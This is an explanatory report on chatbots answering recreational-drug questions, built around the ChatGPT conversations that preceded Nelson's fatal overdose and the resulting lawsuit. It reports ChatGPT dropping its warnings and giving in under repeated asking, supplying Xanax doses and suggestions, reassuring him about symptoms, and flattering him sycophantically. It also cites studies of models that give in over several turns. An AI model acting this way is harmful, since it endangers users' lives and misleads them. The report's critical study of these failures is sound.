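When Drugbot identifies particularly risky behaviour, it urges the user to contact a drug worker, but the user still has to make the call. When the TalkingDrugs reporter asked it about injecting, coming off heroin and mental health, it gave some initial advice each time and recommended organisations that could help. It suggested the emergency services when the reporter described trouble breathing.

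Drugbot gives guidance on dosage, as Meg Jones of Cranstoun and Mark Tudor write in Drink and Drugs News' *Time for a chat*, so the debate over whether chatbots should discuss doses applies to curated tools too. A reviewed figure is less likely to be a myth, but the reviewers don't know how strong the user's pills are either.

A vetted database would have helped more with Nelson's last question. If it had an entry on kratom and benzodiazepines, a tool like this could have repeated a checked warning that didn't include a dose.

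### Small tools and large chatbots

Drugbot is only for adults in the UK, so Nelson couldn't have used it, and it works only in English. Its early mistake about steroids shows that a curated tool can fail near the limits of what its database covers. Its makers sensibly blocked the subject, but people with questions about steroids then had to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal from ChatGPT.

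Other tools have similar limits. The Australian Alcohol and Drug Foundation's chatbot, dib, answers only from the foundation's website. Argentina's Toxibot can report recent drug-check results, which general chatbots would usually lack. This is an advantage when dangerous pills are circulating at a festival.

Far fewer people use these tools than ChatGPT. If one in 10,000 of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each week asked about recreational drugs (an invented rate), that would be 23,000 people a week, nearly Toxibot's total for its entire first year. A company could direct them to a curated tool where one exists, but many would probably rephrase the question instead.

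Evidence that curated tools work is scarce, and nobody has shown that Drugbot or any similar tool reduces overdoses. Cranstoun says professionals checked Drugbot's answers to more than 20,000 questions before the launch, but it gives no error rate. Jones and Tudor write that Drugbot is doing its job if even one person reconsiders a decision or seeks help because of it, but a tool could meet that standard while harming other people.

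Specialisation also doesn't guarantee quality. Uscher-Pines and colleagues found no significant difference between general chatbots and those designed for behavioural health. The behavioural health chatbots weren't necessarily curated drug tools, but the result is a reason to test Drugbot against ChatGPT before assuming Drugbot is better.

### Giving a general chatbot vetted sources

General chatbots can also look things up through *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a chosen library for relevant passages and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. This could combine ChatGPT's reach with a curated tool's sources. Toxibot already combines the two by passing some questions to a version of ChatGPT trained for harm reduction, but its operators warn that they don't control those replies.

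HRIPBench tested whether vetted sources help by giving each model three passages from its harm-reduction sources. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose for nine of the 11 models, including o3-mini, which went from 87.7% to 95.0%. But the researchers had written the questions from the same sources, so those sources contained the answers. Real users will ask about things the sources don't cover.

Even so, the answers to numerical questions improved but were still not good enough to rely on. On drug combinations, the sources eliminated severe underestimates of danger, such as o4-mini's answer about opioids and ketamine, but increased the number of mild ones. That is probably better overall, though someone who trusts the tool more because of its sources might be more likely to act on a mistake.

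Kousar and colleagues separated the effect of facts from the effect of instructions. In some runs they gave the models a sheet of correct dosing facts. In others they gave them a checklist, which told them to check the strength, earlier doses and timing, and to look for missing information. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra were:

| Help given | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Missing information recognised |
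|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Dosing facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| Checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

With the facts, GPT-5.6 Terra answered correctly more often, but it approved just as many prohibited doses and became worse at identifying questions it lacked the information to answer. Six of the eight models became worse at this, probably because a page of exact limits makes a question look answerable even when the user hasn't said what they took.

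For recreational drugs, the checklist may be more useful than the facts. It made GPT-5.6 Terra less accurate overall because more of the model's answers were "I can't tell." That answer is annoying for a paracetamol question that could have been answered properly, but it is usually correct for a powder of unknown strength. A chatbot could follow it with a warning and a question about what else the person has taken.

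*Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* proposes a further check, in which a second component compares every safety answer with the official label before the user sees it. This could work well for Xanax, whose label warns about alcohol and opioids, but kratom and anything sold by a dealer have no such label. The check would have to withhold the dose when there is no label, or answers about the least-studied drugs would pass most easily.

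## Whether warnings and refusals last through long conversations

Refusal and harm reduction both depend on a chatbot keeping to its policy for as long as the person keeps asking. ChatGPT often responded well to Nelson at first and then gave in. SFGATE, drawing on the logs, described two conversations from 2025 that went wrong in different ways.

### 3 February 2025

When Nelson asked about combining a large dose of Xanax with cannabis, ChatGPT first told him at length that it wasn't safe. He later changed his question slightly, describing the amount of Xanax as smaller. ChatGPT then began its advice with "If you still want to try it" and suggested a type of cannabis and an upper limit for the Xanax.

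The change is partly defensible, because a smaller dose of a sedative is less dangerous. But ChatGPT had no good reason to think Nelson's plans had changed. A few messages earlier he had wanted to take a lot, and he may have changed only how he described his plans. A better reply would have agreed that less Xanax is less risky and repeated that the mixture was still unsafe, without giving a figure.

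ChatGPT went from a warning to specific advice within a few messages. The conversation wasn't long, so a fix aimed only at very long chats would have missed it.

### 17 May 2025

The second conversation began with the friend's report of a possible Xanax overdose and lasted about ten hours. ChatGPT first urged Nelson to get help, then kept warning that he was taking dangerous amounts. But it also told him how to lower his tolerance so that a single tablet would affect him strongly, and suggested Xanax for nausea from kratom. Hours later, when he asked about blurred vision and didn't want to hear about the dangers, it mentioned that his nervous system might be depressed. It then called the feeling normal, as long as he didn't have certain worse vision problems.

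ChatGPT never took back its first warning, but it answered each new question more or less separately. It ended up reassuring a user about a new mixture of depressants, even though the user had reportedly taken an enormous overdose the night before.

The last reply identified the likely cause but listed only eye symptoms for him to watch for, although the main danger was to his breathing. He could have had none of those symptoms and still been close to a fatal overdose.

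Nelson asked not to hear about the dangers, which is awkward for supporters of harm reduction because they want chatbots to respect people's wishes and not lecture them. Craig Smolin, the toxicologist, would have refused to answer on those terms. A reasonable compromise is to let users choose the tone of a warning but not whether they get one. For example, "Check that you're breathing normally, and don't stay alone" is calm enough for a worried user.

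### Why the replies may have changed

Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly why ChatGPT gave these answers. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one could be right.

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI admitted that some of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. Its example was a chatbot that first directs a suicidal person to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks the rules. OpenAI didn't mention drugs or explain why this happens.

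One plausible cause is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After hours of drug questions, that text contains many examples of the model answering them, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

According to PPC Land, Nelson's parents allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a compressed *context window*, the amount of earlier text a model can use when it replies, so that old warnings dropped out. This could have happened on 17 May, but the published excerpts don't show it. In the cough syrup conversation, ChatGPT praised Nelson's plan "based on everything you've told me over the last 9 hours". That suggests it still had the earlier messages, though a model can write such a sentence without them.

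Long conversations would produce more failures even if the model's safety training didn't weaken. If each reply follows the policy with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* replies follow it is *p*^*n*. If *p* is 99%, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 replies. Real replies aren't independent, because a bad answer stays in the conversation and may make another more likely.

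ChatGPT stored notes about Nelson. SFGATE reported that his prompt history was "100% full" when he died, and inferred that his earlier conversations heavily influenced the replies. That may be right, but a full history doesn't show which replies it influenced.

According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, ChatGPT recorded Nelson's drug problem on 3 June 2024 and, on 27 June, his interest in drug use. The first note is a reason for caution, but the second could easily encourage more drug advice. Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT used its memory to personalise its drug guidance. The notes are good evidence that ChatGPT had this information, but weaker evidence of how it affected any one answer.

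**Sycophancy.** OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) blamed several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because the users who tried the update liked it.

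The withdrawn update can't explain either conversation, because OpenAI released it after 3 February and returned to an earlier version well before 17 May. The earlier version may still have been sycophantic. The parents allege that ChatGPT quickly reversed its position whenever Nelson showed mild displeasure. They also quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses, but that remark seems to be about the withdrawn update.

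The parents also blame OpenAI's written rules, the Model Spec. They say it required ChatGPT to "inform - not influence" on subjects including drug use, and not to try to change anyone's mind. If so, some of the softening may have come from following those rules. But telling someone that his symptoms are probably temporary also influences him, in the wrong direction.

### How often safe first answers give way

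The closest test to Nelson's situation is in *TAF-MED*, for which Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 conversations. In each, a person with a serious illness, such as a dental abscess with a swollen face, plans to treat it without a doctor. The person first describes the illness and asks for help with medication, then pursues the same aim in different words in two follow-ups. Jamil and Schmitt fixed all three messages in advance, so nobody adapted them to get past a particular model's safeguards.

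They gave the conversations to eight models. A reply counted as unsafe if it recommended or confirmed a drug, gave instructions for taking one, proposed a usable alternative or helped the person obtain it. Adding a warning didn't make such a reply safe. GPT-4o graded the replies, and on a sample, its labels matched those of two doctors 94.3% of the time.

| Model | First replies that were unsafe | Safe first replies followed by an unsafe one |
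|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.4% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.8% | 70.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.0% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.8% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 96.2% |
| All eight | 26.4% | 61.4% |

Most of the failures came at the first follow-up, as in Nelson's February conversation. Across all the models, the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% to 63.0% at the second message, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Some models recovered, but by then a user would already have read the unsafe advice.

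A reply counted as unsafe even if it only confirmed the usual drug for a condition, so the 61.4% is not a rate of dangerous doses. A harm-reduction worker might allow some of those replies. In the conversations aimed at a dose or schedule, 54.7% of the safe first replies were later followed by an unsafe one. The researchers also tested the models without an app's own instructions and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so ChatGPT itself might behave differently.

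The results still show a serious weakness in tests that use single questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro had fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini but gave in far more often afterwards. HRIPBench would miss that difference, as would the 60 prompts that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent repeatedly to GPT-4o.

Tests with longer conversations had similar results. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models from several developers gave fewer safe responses as users kept pursuing a harmful aim. Its results don't separate the effect of the conversation's length from that of the user's persistence. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because if persistence is the main problem, starting a new chat won't protect someone who keeps asking.

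*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured sycophancy on medical questions in five models. The models gave in to the user in 6.99% of multi-turn responses, compared with 2.53% of single-turn ones. The rates ranged from 14.12% in multi-turn chats for a version of DeepSeek R1 to under 1% for GPT-OSS-120B.

People also reveal relevant facts gradually. Someone may well mention kratom in one message, Xanax in the next and alcohol only if asked. In tasks unrelated to drugs, models do 39% worse on average when the instructions arrive over several messages, according to a finding cited in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026).

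### What memory adds

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 American students. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without information about each student, and measured how often the models failed to point out that the user had done something wrong.

Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student, increased this kind of sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI had said in May 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. These results are some evidence of such an effect for several models, though they come from advice about disputes, not drugs.

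Memory can make chatbots less safe as well as less honest. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that chatbots with harmless memories complied with more harmful requests in most categories than the same models without memory. Systems that stored detailed episodes did worst, and those that stored more abstract notes did better.

But memory can preserve a warning too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that a memory system called Zep produced less sycophancy later if the assistant had originally challenged the user's mistake. On moral questions, the sycophancy rate was 15.7% after a challenge and 24.8% after a supportive reply. On scientific questions, the rates were 3.6% and 8.5%. If the same holds for drugs, ChatGPT's praise for Nelson's plans may have affected later conversations, and saving its warnings might have helped.

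### Whether current models do better

Newer models seem less sycophantic, but they don't reliably keep to a refusal. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), Guo, Yan and colleagues tested 17 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on multiple-choice medical questions. They introduced wrong answers one at a time and counted a model as successful only if it resisted all of them.

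On difficult real cases, GPT-4o's accuracy was 16.8 percentage points lower than when it was given all the options at once, while GPT-5.2's was only 2.3 points lower. When the correct answer was removed, so that the model had to keep choosing "none of the above", GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 50 points and GPT-5.2's by 29.5. GPT-5.2 was good at sticking to a correct answer, but it was still fairly easy to persuade it to give an answer when it should have withheld one.

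OpenAI's own figures are better. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that OpenAI considered its updated GPT-5 more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the update covered psychosis and mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These gains suggest training can make safeguards last longer. OpenAI hasn't reported a similar test for drug use, and GPT-5.4's results on self-treatment are a reason not to assume the improvement carries over. Jamil and Schmitt didn't test the GPT-6 models, which may do better.

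### How each policy fails

When a model answers a question it had refused, the answer may lack safeguards, because a company that trains a model only to decline has little reason to train it to ask about alcohol or list the signs of an overdose. The user also learns that persistence works, though this kind of failure is at least easy to detect.

A warning that weakens over a conversation turns into reassurance, as it did on 17 May. This change is harder to detect because the reply can still contain correct facts. The reassurance may also be more persuasive than it would be from a chatbot that had never warned Nelson, because he could reasonably have thought that ChatGPT had considered the danger and decided he was fine.

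Guo and colleagues' results suggest that chatbots may abandon refusals more often than warnings, since the models defended facts better than they defended declining to choose an answer. The comparison is loose, because answering "none of the above" on a medical exam isn't a safety refusal. If the pattern does hold for drug questions, a user whose chatbot fails to withhold a dose has some protection from having read why the mixture is dangerous, but Nelson's last exchange shows how limited that protection is.

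Ending the conversation, as his mother proposes, would stop this kind of drift only within a single chat. If Nelson had opened a new chat that evening to ask about blurred vision, ChatGPT might have answered more cautiously, as models tend to in a first reply, but it might also have had no information about the overdose.

### Fixed rules for dangerous combinations

A company could use separate software, rather than the model's judgement, to handle the most dangerous drug combinations. The software would check each draft reply against a list of these combinations, such as opioid-like drugs with benzodiazepines, and block any dose or any suggestion to take one drug on top of the other. It would apply the same rule however long the conversation ran and whatever the user said.

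OpenAI already has software that automatically blocks some replies, though the company admits the software sometimes underestimates how serious the content is. A rule about drug combinations could have blocked the advice on 17 May to use Xanax for kratom nausea, and the similar advice two weeks later. It wouldn't have caught the reply about blurred vision, because that reply didn't recommend taking anything. Catching it would need a second rule that requires emergency instructions whenever someone reports symptoms after mixing depressants.

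The software would have to recognise slang and keep track of a drug the user mentioned hours earlier. It would also block some legitimate questions, such as those from a nurse or a patient whose doctor prescribes both drugs. But it could check the current conversation without saving anything new, so it would add little privacy risk.

Telling a model to be careful with its memory is less dependable. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), this instruction improved DeepSeek-V4-Flash's performance by 31.6% on cases where the model had the full dialogue and its memory conflicted with the evidence. It also made useful personalisation 13% to 21% worse across the systems tested. That trade-off might be acceptable for drug questions, but not for every conversation.

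### Recognising a pattern across chats

A single question about cough syrup is less worrying than months of increasing use. Courts have sometimes expected pharmacists to notice such patterns, and OpenAI now has a system that could notice them too. A specially trained model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, called *safety summaries*, for use in later chats. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

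For now the summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, but doesn't mention drugs. Given the research on personalisation, short notes seem a better design than detailed memories. But ChatGPT already had a note about Nelson's drug problem, so another would have helped only if OpenAI had also trained the model to respond to it with more caution.

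The privacy risk is much higher than with a fixed rule, because the company would keep a record of someone's illegal drug use. A mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a worried parent as a drug user. Users also have reason to doubt that their records will stay private. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations in a copyright case. In May 2026 Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws on consent, accuracy and data retention.

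A short retention period would reduce these risks, but the chatbot could then miss a problem that develops over 18 months. Letting users see, correct and delete the notes would be fairer, although someone who wants more drug advice could delete the warning.

### Handing over to a person

OpenAI has staff who review conversations when its systems detect a plan to harm someone else, and it may contact the police if the threat is imminent. In August 2025 it said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It also makes sense not to report drug use to the police, because people who expect a chatbot to report them will leave out what they have taken or not ask at all.

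A voluntary handover would intrude less on privacy. ChatGPT could offer a button that calls a poison centre or emergency services and shares the conversation only if the user agrees. The best time to offer it was at the start of the 17 May conversation, when a friend was typing and already looking for help. By the time Nelson asked about his vision, he was trying to avoid hearing about the danger and might well have ignored the button.

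Alerting a relative without permission would be more intrusive, particularly for an adult. Turner-Scott told SFGATE that her son would have hated the idea. An opt-in feature like Trusted Contact avoids that problem but won't reach many people who hide their drug use from their families. They might be more willing to call a stranger at a poison centre, if the chatbot were still offering that option ten hours into the conversation.

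## What the lawsuit and the law ask of chatbot makers

Nelson's parents filed *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* in San Francisco County Superior Court on 12 May 2026. If they win on the claim that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, chatbot makers will have a reason to refuse more drug questions, but a win on the claim that it failed to warn their son will give makers a reason to explain more.

### The parents' claims

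The defendants are four OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the four, OpenAI Group PBC, didn't exist when Nelson died, but the parents say it inherited liability when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. PPC Land lists nine claims:

- Strict product liability, once for defective design and once for failure to warn. Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product even if it was careful.
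- Negligence, for the same two failures. Here the parents have to show that OpenAI didn't take reasonable care.
- Negligence based on the unauthorised practice of medicine.
- Violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.
- Negligent undertaking, against Altman personally.
- Wrongful death, which compensates the parents for their own loss, and a survival action, which continues the claims Nelson could have brought himself.

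The parents blame GPT-4o's memory, humanlike manner, sycophancy, compressed context window and techniques for keeping people in conversation. They say ChatGPT remembered Nelson's drug use too well and also that it lost track of its own warnings. Both could be true, because stored notes last for months while the text of an old chat drops out of the context window. A model could therefore keep the fact that he was interested in drugs and lose the reasons it had given him for caution.

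OpenAI's internal records might settle why the answers changed. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, so the parents' experts may learn more than anyone can from published excerpts.

The complaint also describes advice that was mostly absent from early coverage. On 2 May 2025, ChatGPT allegedly gave Nelson two plans for lowering his kratom tolerance and suggested phenibut to ease withdrawal. Phenibut is a depressant that US regulators haven't approved, and according to the complaint it can cause addiction after as few as three days. This is a strong example for the parents because suggesting another addictive depressant to someone with a known drug problem was a bad idea, whatever he did next.

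In their claim against Altman, the parents allege that he moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google announcement, and overruled staff who wanted more time for safety testing. They say months of planned tests shrank to about a week. David Dinielli, who supervises the Yale Law School project that helped bring the case, said in Tech Justice Law's press release that Altman had "circumvented his own company's safety procedures".

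Even if all of that is true, the link to Nelson's death is fairly weak. He died more than a year after the launch, and OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times by then. The parents would have to show that longer testing would have exposed the problem with drug questions and that OpenAI would have fixed it. Even without longer testing, OpenAI had more than a year of public use in which to notice the problem, which helps the ordinary negligence claims more than the claim against Altman.

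### What they want the court to order

The parents want compensatory and punitive damages. They also want hard-coded refusals and conversations that end automatically, which supporters of refusal favour, and "comprehensive safety warnings", which are closer to what harm-reduction supporters want. These requests are compatible if a refusal can include a warning, but the court would have to specify this in its order. Otherwise, OpenAI could meet the refusal requirement by bringing back the flat refusal of 2023.

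The parents also ask for ChatGPT Health to be paused until independent third parties certify it as safe. They cite the study of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies, which used 60 clinician-written cases. Some of the missed cases involved respiratory failure, which makes the study especially relevant to a death like Nelson's. But the study took place after he died, so it is better evidence for pausing the product than for what OpenAI knew in May 2025.

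A pause might not achieve much by itself, because people would presumably take the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT, which would answer without their medical records.

The parents reportedly also want OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, although PPC Land's list of remedies doesn't include this. OpenAI has already retired the model from ChatGPT, so destroying it would mainly prevent its return. Both sides might want to keep it until the trial is over, because experts could give it Nelson's last conversation many times and count how often it recommends Xanax.

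### The coordinated cases

California courts can group similar lawsuits under one judge for pretrial work. Lawyers for several families requested this in a November 2025 petition, Social Media Victims Law Center's *In re* (2025). OpenAI supported grouping the cases, and two plaintiffs opposed it. In February 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 cases and put them on hold until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The cases came from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, as Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains.

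The plaintiffs in those 12 cases mostly allege psychological harm, such as ChatGPT reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Nelson's parents blame the same model and some of the same features, so a ruling on whether GPT-4o is a product would matter greatly to their case. A verdict about delusions would do much less to settle whether a chatbot should answer dosing questions.

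It isn't clear whether the Nelson case has joined the group. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that many of Tech Justice Law's earlier suits have joined and that the organization expects its October cases to follow. Tech Justice Law listed the Nelson case as active in May. A court does not seem to have ruled on its merits since then, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (1 December 2026) still treats OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question.

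OpenAI's defence in another case gives some idea of what it may argue. A woman sued over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The first argument would be weaker against Nelson's parents, because their son told ChatGPT about the kratom and asked about adding Xanax. OpenAI could answer that no employee read the conversation, but it would be awkward for the company to argue that it didn't have the information when it built a memory feature so that ChatGPT could use what people tell it.

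### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products. If ChatGPT is legally a service, or a source of ideas like a book, the parents lose their two strict liability claims but can still argue negligence.

The most useful precedent may be a 1991 ruling about a mushroom guide. Two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the guide sued its publisher, G. P. Putnam's Sons. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The judges said the book differed from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to work as designed.

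Bad dosing advice from ChatGPT looks a lot like an error in a mushroom guide, but the differences favour the parents. ChatGPT wrote its reply for Nelson after he had described what he took, whereas a guide has the same text for every reader, and readers can't tell it that they have already eaten the mushroom.

The best-known ruling about a chatbot is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

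That line is hard to apply to Nelson's case. Losing track of a warning after a few hours sounds like a defect in the app, while recommending Xanax sounds more like expression. This may be why his parents devote so much of their complaint to memory, sycophancy and other design features. But Nelson died from mixing drugs, and ChatGPT's most direct link to that mixture is its recommendation. The less his parents rely on what ChatGPT said, the harder it is to show that it caused his death.

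*Garcia* also does not bind California judges, though they may follow it. It was an early ruling by a trial court in another state, and a higher court is unlikely to review it because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects media and technology companies from tort liability over allegedly harmful speech, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The judge wasn't prepared to decide, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The same dispute has come up in the Florida State shooting case, where one victim's widow argues that free speech doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

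The case for protecting chatbot output as speech is that people have a right to receive information, and a company that has to pay for every harmful sentence will remove many useful ones. The case against it is that nobody at OpenAI chose the words Nelson read. Protection also wouldn't necessarily end the lawsuit, since patients can sue doctors for careless advice even though that advice is speech too.

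A ruling that gave chatbot output strong free-speech protection would help supporters of harm reduction, because it would make it difficult for a state to stop chatbots from explaining why opioids and sedatives are dangerous together. But it might also protect the reply that gave Nelson a dose. Supporters of harm reduction would probably do best if courts protected general drug information but left companies liable for careless advice to one person.

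OpenAI's other possible defense is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, if a forum user recommends a lethal mixture, the forum usually isn't liable.

ChatGPT composed its reply to Nelson, so it isn't obvious that anyone else provided it. OpenAI could point out that the model learned from other people's writing, but the statute also treats anyone partly responsible for creating information as its provider. The defence therefore looks weak, but Character Technologies didn't rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*, so that case doesn't show how a court would rule on it.

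*Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that in November 2025 a California judge rejected the Section 230 defence of several social media companies, even though they host other people's posts, and sent three cases to test trials. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a growing distinction between claims about users' content and claims about a company's own design or warnings. Companies can still contest duty, injury and causation. In *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a federal court in New York dismissed claims about gambling addiction because New York law required a physical injury. Nelson's parents don't face that obstacle because he died, but causation could be difficult to prove.

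If fear of lawsuits makes ChatGPT refuse a question and the person finds a dangerous answer on a forum, nobody may be liable for that answer, because Section 230 generally protects forums from liability for what their users post. The law therefore puts much more pressure on chatbots, which companies can test and improve, than on the forums where refused users may end up.

### Nelson's choices and OpenAI's terms

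Turner-Scott's case can succeed in California even though she has accepted that her son chose to take the drugs. She and her husband have to show that ChatGPT's advice was a substantial factor in his death, but not that it was the only cause. The jury can then reduce the damages by Nelson's share of the fault. If it set the damages at $10 million and put 40% of the fault on him (both figures are hypothetical), OpenAI would owe $6 million.

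OpenAI could point to the condition about alcohol, which Nelson either ignored or forgot. His parents could answer that ChatGPT had information about his addiction and had encouraged him for months. It is unclear how a jury would weigh these arguments, especially as the log doesn't include the time he took the Xanax.

OpenAI might also argue that Nelson broke its rules. It similarly argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT and violated its terms. Its ban on illicit activities would cover many of Nelson's questions, though probably not his last one.

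A plaintiff can also use a company's terms against it. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over legal help that ChatGPT gave a woman named Dela Torre. OpenAI told people in its usage policies not to rely on ChatGPT for legal advice, and Nippon Life treats this as proof that OpenAI foresaw the danger but changed the terms instead of the software, National Law Review reports. Nelson's parents could make the same argument about medical advice. Terms may also not bind users if a company keeps changing them. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman told KQED, in a story about a different AI company, that courts are "inconsistent on this issue" and that much depends on how the terms appear on the screen.

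Courts have a good reason not to give the terms of use much weight in these cases. If a user's violation of them defeated a legal claim, a company could ban dosing questions in its terms, let its chatbot answer them anyway, and blame the user when something went wrong. The company would have little reason to make the answers safer or have the chatbot refuse.

### California's new laws

Three California laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 are relevant to cases like this one, but none specifies how a chatbot should answer a drug question.

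Under AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't use the defense that GPT-4o recommended Xanax on its own, but it can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame Nelson's own conduct.

AB 489 bars AI products from using terms or phrases that imply their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Nelson's parents argue that ChatGPT did this when it judged his tolerance, predicted how drugs would affect someone of his weight and recommended amounts. That argument seems weak, because a chatbot can give a specific dose without implying that it is a doctor, and no doctor would have answered many of Nelson's drug questions that way. A company could probably comply with AB 489 just by adding a clear disclaimer.

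SB 243 covers *companion chatbots*, which can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. ChatGPT may or may not qualify, but it allegedly told Nelson "You're never alone," which would support an argument that it does. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

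A reminder to take a break might have been useful during the ten-hour conversation of 17 May 2025, but SB 243 requires those reminders only for minors, and Nelson was an adult. The crisis procedure it requires doesn't cover accidental overdoses either. A chatbot could comply fully with the law and still give the same advice about Xanax.

Timing is another problem for his parents. California laws don't normally apply to events that happened before they took effect, so AB 489 and SB 243 probably can't make OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT wrote in 2025. AB 489 could still support a court order about ChatGPT's future behaviour. AB 316 is more likely to apply to the whole case, because it limits what a defendant can argue in court and the parents sued after it took effect.

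### Which answers each claim rewards

The table gives a rough estimate of the legal risk of each of three possible chatbot replies to Nelson's last question, assuming that courts accept the claims at all.

| Reply | Unlicensed practice | Failure to warn | Defective design |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that. Please see a doctor." | Low | Moderate, since he has said what he took | Moderate, if a more protective reply was feasible |
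| "Don't take the Xanax", with the reason and emergency advice | Moderate, since this is advice about his own body | Low | Low |
| A warning, then a dose | High | High | High |

All three claims count against the reply Nelson got. They differ on whether a company should prefer the flat refusal or the firm warning.

**Unlicensed practice.** California forbids anyone without a licence from diagnosing or treating a physical or mental condition. Advice can break this rule even if it is correct, so the safest course for a company is to say nothing about any particular person's body. Taken literally, the rule might even cover telling Nelson "Don't take the Xanax", which was the most useful advice a chatbot could have given that night.

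The remedies sought in these cases can be broad. Nippon Life wants the court to bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. A similar order about medicine could easily lead a company to refuse far more than dosing questions, because its lawyers wouldn't want to risk a court counting information as treatment.

Nelson's parents have framed their claim about unlicensed medical advice as negligence. A missing licence doesn't hurt anyone by itself, so they should still have to show that the advice was careless and contributed to his death. A court that insisted on this could hold the chatbot's maker liable for the dosing advice without discouraging safety warnings.

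The **failure-to-warn** claim favours fuller warnings over a flat refusal like the one in 2023. OpenAI's obvious defence is that ChatGPT did warn Nelson, at one point bluntly. OpenAI could also argue that he had ignored earlier warnings, so another wouldn't have changed what he did.

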